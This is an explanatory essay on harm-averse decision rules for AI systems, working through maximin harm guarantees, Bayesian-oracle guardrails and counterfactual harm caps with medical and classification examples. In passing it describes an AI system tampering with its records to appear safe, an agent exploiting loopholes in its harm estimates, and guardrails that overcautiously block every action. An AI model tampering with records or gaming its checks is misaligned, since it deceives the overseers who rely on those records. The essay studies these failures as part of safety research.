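Factual objectives and the maximin rule can both lead to needless harm, but they differ in how much harm they allow. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages Alice's health and learns from a reward that includes feedback from clinicians, who penalize it when departing from standard treatment hurts her. The learned reward might count deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1. This works until the environment changes and treatment 1 becomes the drug that causes deaths.

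Such a reward does not limit harm. If the reward includes no special penalty for treatment 1, the assistant gives that drug whenever it raises survival at all, even from 0.50 to 0.51. The drug may then kill 49% of patients while saving 50%. A maximin system with λ = 1 that has learned the new survival rates would not give the drug. It might give the worse of two good drugs, but the benefit of any drug it gives will be at least twice the harm.

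### Errors in the predictions

The guarantee depends on m0 and m1, and it is very sensitive to errors in them when outcomes are nearly certain. Suppose 90% of patients survive on standard care, λ is 10, and the system predicts that 99.2% will survive on a new drug. Deaths would fall from 10% to 0.8%, a factor of 12.5. The system requires a factor of at least 11, so it gives the drug. If the true survival rate is 98.5%, the factor is only 6.7 and the system should have refused. In the worst causal model, the drug saves 10% of patients and kills 1.5%, so the benefit is 6.7 times the harm, less than the guaranteed 11 times.

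The prediction was wrong by 0.7 percentage points. The same error in the running example would hardly matter.

| Survival untreated or on standard care | Predicted survival on the drug | Actual survival | Refusal threshold as predicted | Actual refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.793 | 1.5 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.992 | 0.985 | 11.5 | 5.7 |

When survival rates are high, the threshold depends on a ratio of death rates with a small denominator, so small errors in those rates can cause large errors in the ratio. A highly harm-averse system mostly approves drugs with high survival rates, because few other drugs pass. Even if the death rate on standard care were known exactly, a trial would need about 26,000 patients on the new drug to distinguish a death rate of 0.8% from the cutoff of 0.91% at the usual 95% confidence level.

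Confidence limits restore the guarantee in a weaker form. Raising m0 or lowering m1 always makes the drug score worse under the maximin rule, so the system can use the highest plausible m0 and the lowest plausible m1. The promised ratio then holds whenever the true values lie within these limits.

When a system chooses among many drugs, the limits have to hold for all of them at once, not just for each one separately. Suppose 100 drugs all have a true survival rate of 0.8, against 0.5 untreated, and the system's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 100 such errors is typically 2.5 standard deviations, so the best-looking drug will have a predicted survival rate of about 0.85. Its refusal threshold will appear to be 2.3 when it is really 1.5, so a system with λ = 2 will give a drug it should refuse.

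### Errors in the utilities

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the utility function. Suppose the system counts only survival, but the drug in the running example leaves half of its survivors blind, and patients value life without sight half as much as life with it. The drug then raises average utility only from 0.5 to 0.6. In the worst model, 20% of all patients would have lived in good health but are killed by the drug, and another 30% are blinded by it, so the expected harm is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. The correct refusal threshold is 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29, but the system calculates 1.5 because it ignores blindness.

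Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse agents are still vulnerable to model misspecification, failures of robustness and unsafe exploration. Their results identify another failure mode but do not eliminate any of the known ones.

### When the environment changes

The maximin guarantee holds after any change in the environment, provided that the system learns the new outcome distributions. This can be difficult for a system that has stopped using the default. Suppose better nursing raises survival without the drug from 0.5 to 0.7, while survival on the drug stays at 0.8. The true refusal threshold falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so a system with λ = 1 should stop giving the drug. But because it gives the drug to everyone, it gets no data on untreated patients, and its estimate of m0 stays at 0.5.

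The developers could have the system withhold the drug from a small random group to keep the estimate current. An ethics committee may object because those patients would go without a drug that the system's rule recommends.

### What the default hides

Staying with the default always satisfies the guarantee, however good the alternative is. Suppose 70% of patients survive on a hospital's standard drug and 80% would survive on a new one. The new drug's refusal threshold is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so a system with λ = 1 keeps the old drug. Ten more patients in every hundred then die than would on the new one, but none of these deaths counts as harm. If the developers had chosen no treatment as the default, with a survival rate of 50%, the old drug would score 0.4 and the new one 0.6, and the same system would give the new drug.

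Richens and colleagues cite Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm humanity or stand by while others harm it. They note that it isn't clear whether the second half describes harm or a failure to benefit. A maximin system whose default is to do nothing obeys only the first half. If the default is a helpful action instead, the rule also covers inaction, but the system then needs strong evidence to switch to a better action.

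Measuring harm against the default can also permit conduct that most people would object to. In an example from the same paper, Alice robs Bob of $1, which stops Eve from robbing him of $2. Bob would have been $1 worse off if Alice had done nothing, so the standard measure gives the robbery zero harm and a benefit of $1. An AI system using that measure could take Bob's dollar at any λ. Richens and colleagues would use the path-specific measure here, which holds Eve's conduct fixed and gives a harm of $1.

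They don't recommend this measure in every case, however. In a companion case, Alice shoots Bob to spare him a death by torture that Eve is about to inflict. The causal model is the same with the variables relabelled, but this time they think the right measure is the total harm, which is zero. Even a system that knew the model perfectly therefore couldn't tell from it which measure to use, so somebody has to decide that beforehand.

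### Many decisions

The guarantee limits expected harm in each decision, so total harm can grow with the number of decisions. In the running example with λ = 1.5, the largest possible harm is 0.2 per patient. A system that treats a million patients may therefore kill up to 200,000 who would have lived, though it would then also save 500,000 who would have died. The ratio of deaths caused to lives saved is the same as for one patient, but a regulator might also care about the total. Because one system gives the same drug everywhere, the harm doesn't average out across patients as it might among doctors who choose differently.

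The total risk over a sequence of actions matters most when a single harmful event ends the process. A limit that looks strict for one action can give almost no protection over a long sequence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which each action has an independent 0.1 probability of harm, so the chance of at least one harmful event in 25 actions is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93.

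A cap on total harm avoids this, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a version that maximizes the average outcome subject to a limit on the discounted sum of harm rates. But a cap also limits how often the system can choose a treatment that might cause harm. If the developers allow ten expected deaths in total and treating each patient might add up to 0.2, a system that plans for the largest possible harm can treat only 50 patients before returning to the default, however good the drug is.

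### Doubt about what an action will do

So far the uncertainty has mostly been about the coupling, that is, about what would have happened otherwise. Bengio and colleagues study uncertainty about what an action will do. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom has the correct theory. The majority may outvote that member, but if the committee adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability cannot be higher.

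The method gives each theory a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. A guardrail then blocks an action if any remaining theory gives it a harm probability above a limit C. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method keeps the true theory at every step, so the highest harm probability among the remaining theories is never below the one the true theory gives.

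In their setting, if observations are independent draws from one distribution and the theories all make different predictions, the probability of the true theory tends to 1. Couplings all make the same predictions about every trial, so trial data leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Suppose a system assigns prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to harms of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the running example. After a million patients, those probabilities have not changed.

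The ranking method still works in this case, since it doesn't require the models to make different predictions. With α = 0.05, all three models stay on the list and the cautious estimate of harm is 0.2, as under the maximin rule. With α = 0.15, the model with a harm of 0.2 drops out and the estimate falls to 0.1. If that model is the true one, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.005. The maximin rule in effect keeps every coupling on the list, so it doesn't rely on a prior that no trial could correct.

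Bengio and colleagues find the same structure in a different problem. One theory concerns whether harm has occurred, and another concerns whether the records show harm. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so data can't distinguish them, and an AI system that tampered with its records would look safe under the second theory. If both theories remain under consideration and the first counts tampering as harm, the system can avoid tampering even the first time.

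### Blocking an action and weighing it

They treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leave its definition open. If the event is simply the patient's death, a guardrail with C = 0.1 blocks both treatments in the running example, since 20% of patients die on either one. It also blocks giving no treatment, since 50% die without it. In their experiment, an episode ends when the guardrail rejects every action, but rejecting every action for a patient means giving no treatment. A maximin harm rule avoids this problem because it compares each action with the default and weighs benefit against harm.

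Caution also reduces reward here. In the experiment, an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 steps and has to learn each option's average reward. Any reward above a certain size blows up the machine, which kills the agent and ends the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. For an action with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Bengio and colleagues list a limit on overcaution among their open problems, along with errors in the learned estimates and the risk that the agent finds loopholes in them.

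A system could combine both kinds of caution by keeping a list of plausible theories about m0 and m1 and treating only if τ ≥ λ·h_hi under every theory on the list. If the true theory is on the list, then whenever the system treats, the condition holds for the true survival rates, so benefit is at least 1 + λ times harm. The list contains the true theory with probability at least 1 − δ, so the guarantee holds with at least that probability.

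Suppose survival rises from 0.5 to 0.8 under one theory on the list and from 0.5 to 0.65 under a less likely one. The refusal threshold is 1.5 under the first theory and 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43 under the second, so the system uses 0.43. If the first theory is true, more data will eventually rule out the second and raise the threshold to 1.5. Raising it further would require information about the coupling.

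### Systems that come close

No published experiment seems to have let an AI system make decisions under a maximin or minimax-regret harm rule, though several come close. For example, the counterfactual policies of Lally and colleagues allow for many causal models, but they guarantee a reward and do not limit harm.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* penalizes harm under an assumed coupling. It tests the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 monthly measurements each, and measures harm relative to one of four drug combinations. An ordinary learned policy has an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With the largest penalty, the harm rate falls to between 0.065 and 0.077, depending on the assumed correlation, and the average outcome falls by 16 to 19%. The paper calls this outcome comparable, which seems generous. The ordinary policy's harm rate is also exactly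 0.268 at all three correlations, although the paper's formula for harm depends on the correlation. The table therefore gives little information about how much the estimates would change under a different coupling.

The nearest thing to a robust rule in a working AI system is a cap on harm. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study systems that help people classify images in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. A classifier narrows the possible labels to a short list, and the person must choose from it. This can raise accuracy, but it harms someone who would have been right alone and finds the correct label missing. The default for judging harm is the person working without help.

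The main experiments assume that a person who would be right with a longer list would also be right with a shorter one, provided that both lists include the correct label. Harm is then the share of cases in which the person would be right alone but the list omits the correct label, which the developers can measure before anyone uses the system. The data include 32,431 predictions by 145 people on noisy images with 16 possible labels. Every system that shortened the lists caused some harm on average. A 1% cap on harm ruled out the most accurate system, so meeting the cap meant giving up some accuracy.

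That assumption is about individual counterfactuals, so no experiment can confirm it. Straitouri and colleagues also offer a version with a testable assumption, that people are right at least as *often* with the shorter list. If the list includes the correct label, the share of people harmed cannot exceed the share who are wrong with the list, which cannot exceed the share who are wrong alone. This limit holds for every coupling, so it is robust in the sense of the harm rules.

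The guarantee is also very loose, and the reported gap between its limits is often large. The jump at the default explains part of this. A list of all 16 labels changes nothing and harms nobody, but the limit on harm is 22.9%, because that is how often people working alone on the noisiest images in the study are wrong. To get the limit down to 5%, the lists would have to omit the correct label in at least 78% of the cases that people get wrong on their own, which would make the system of little use to them. Measuring how often people are right with each list would tighten the limit, because the system could then use their actual error rate with the list instead of the rate without it. Straitouri and colleagues have such data for one classifier, with 194,407 predictions by 2,751 people who chose from its lists.
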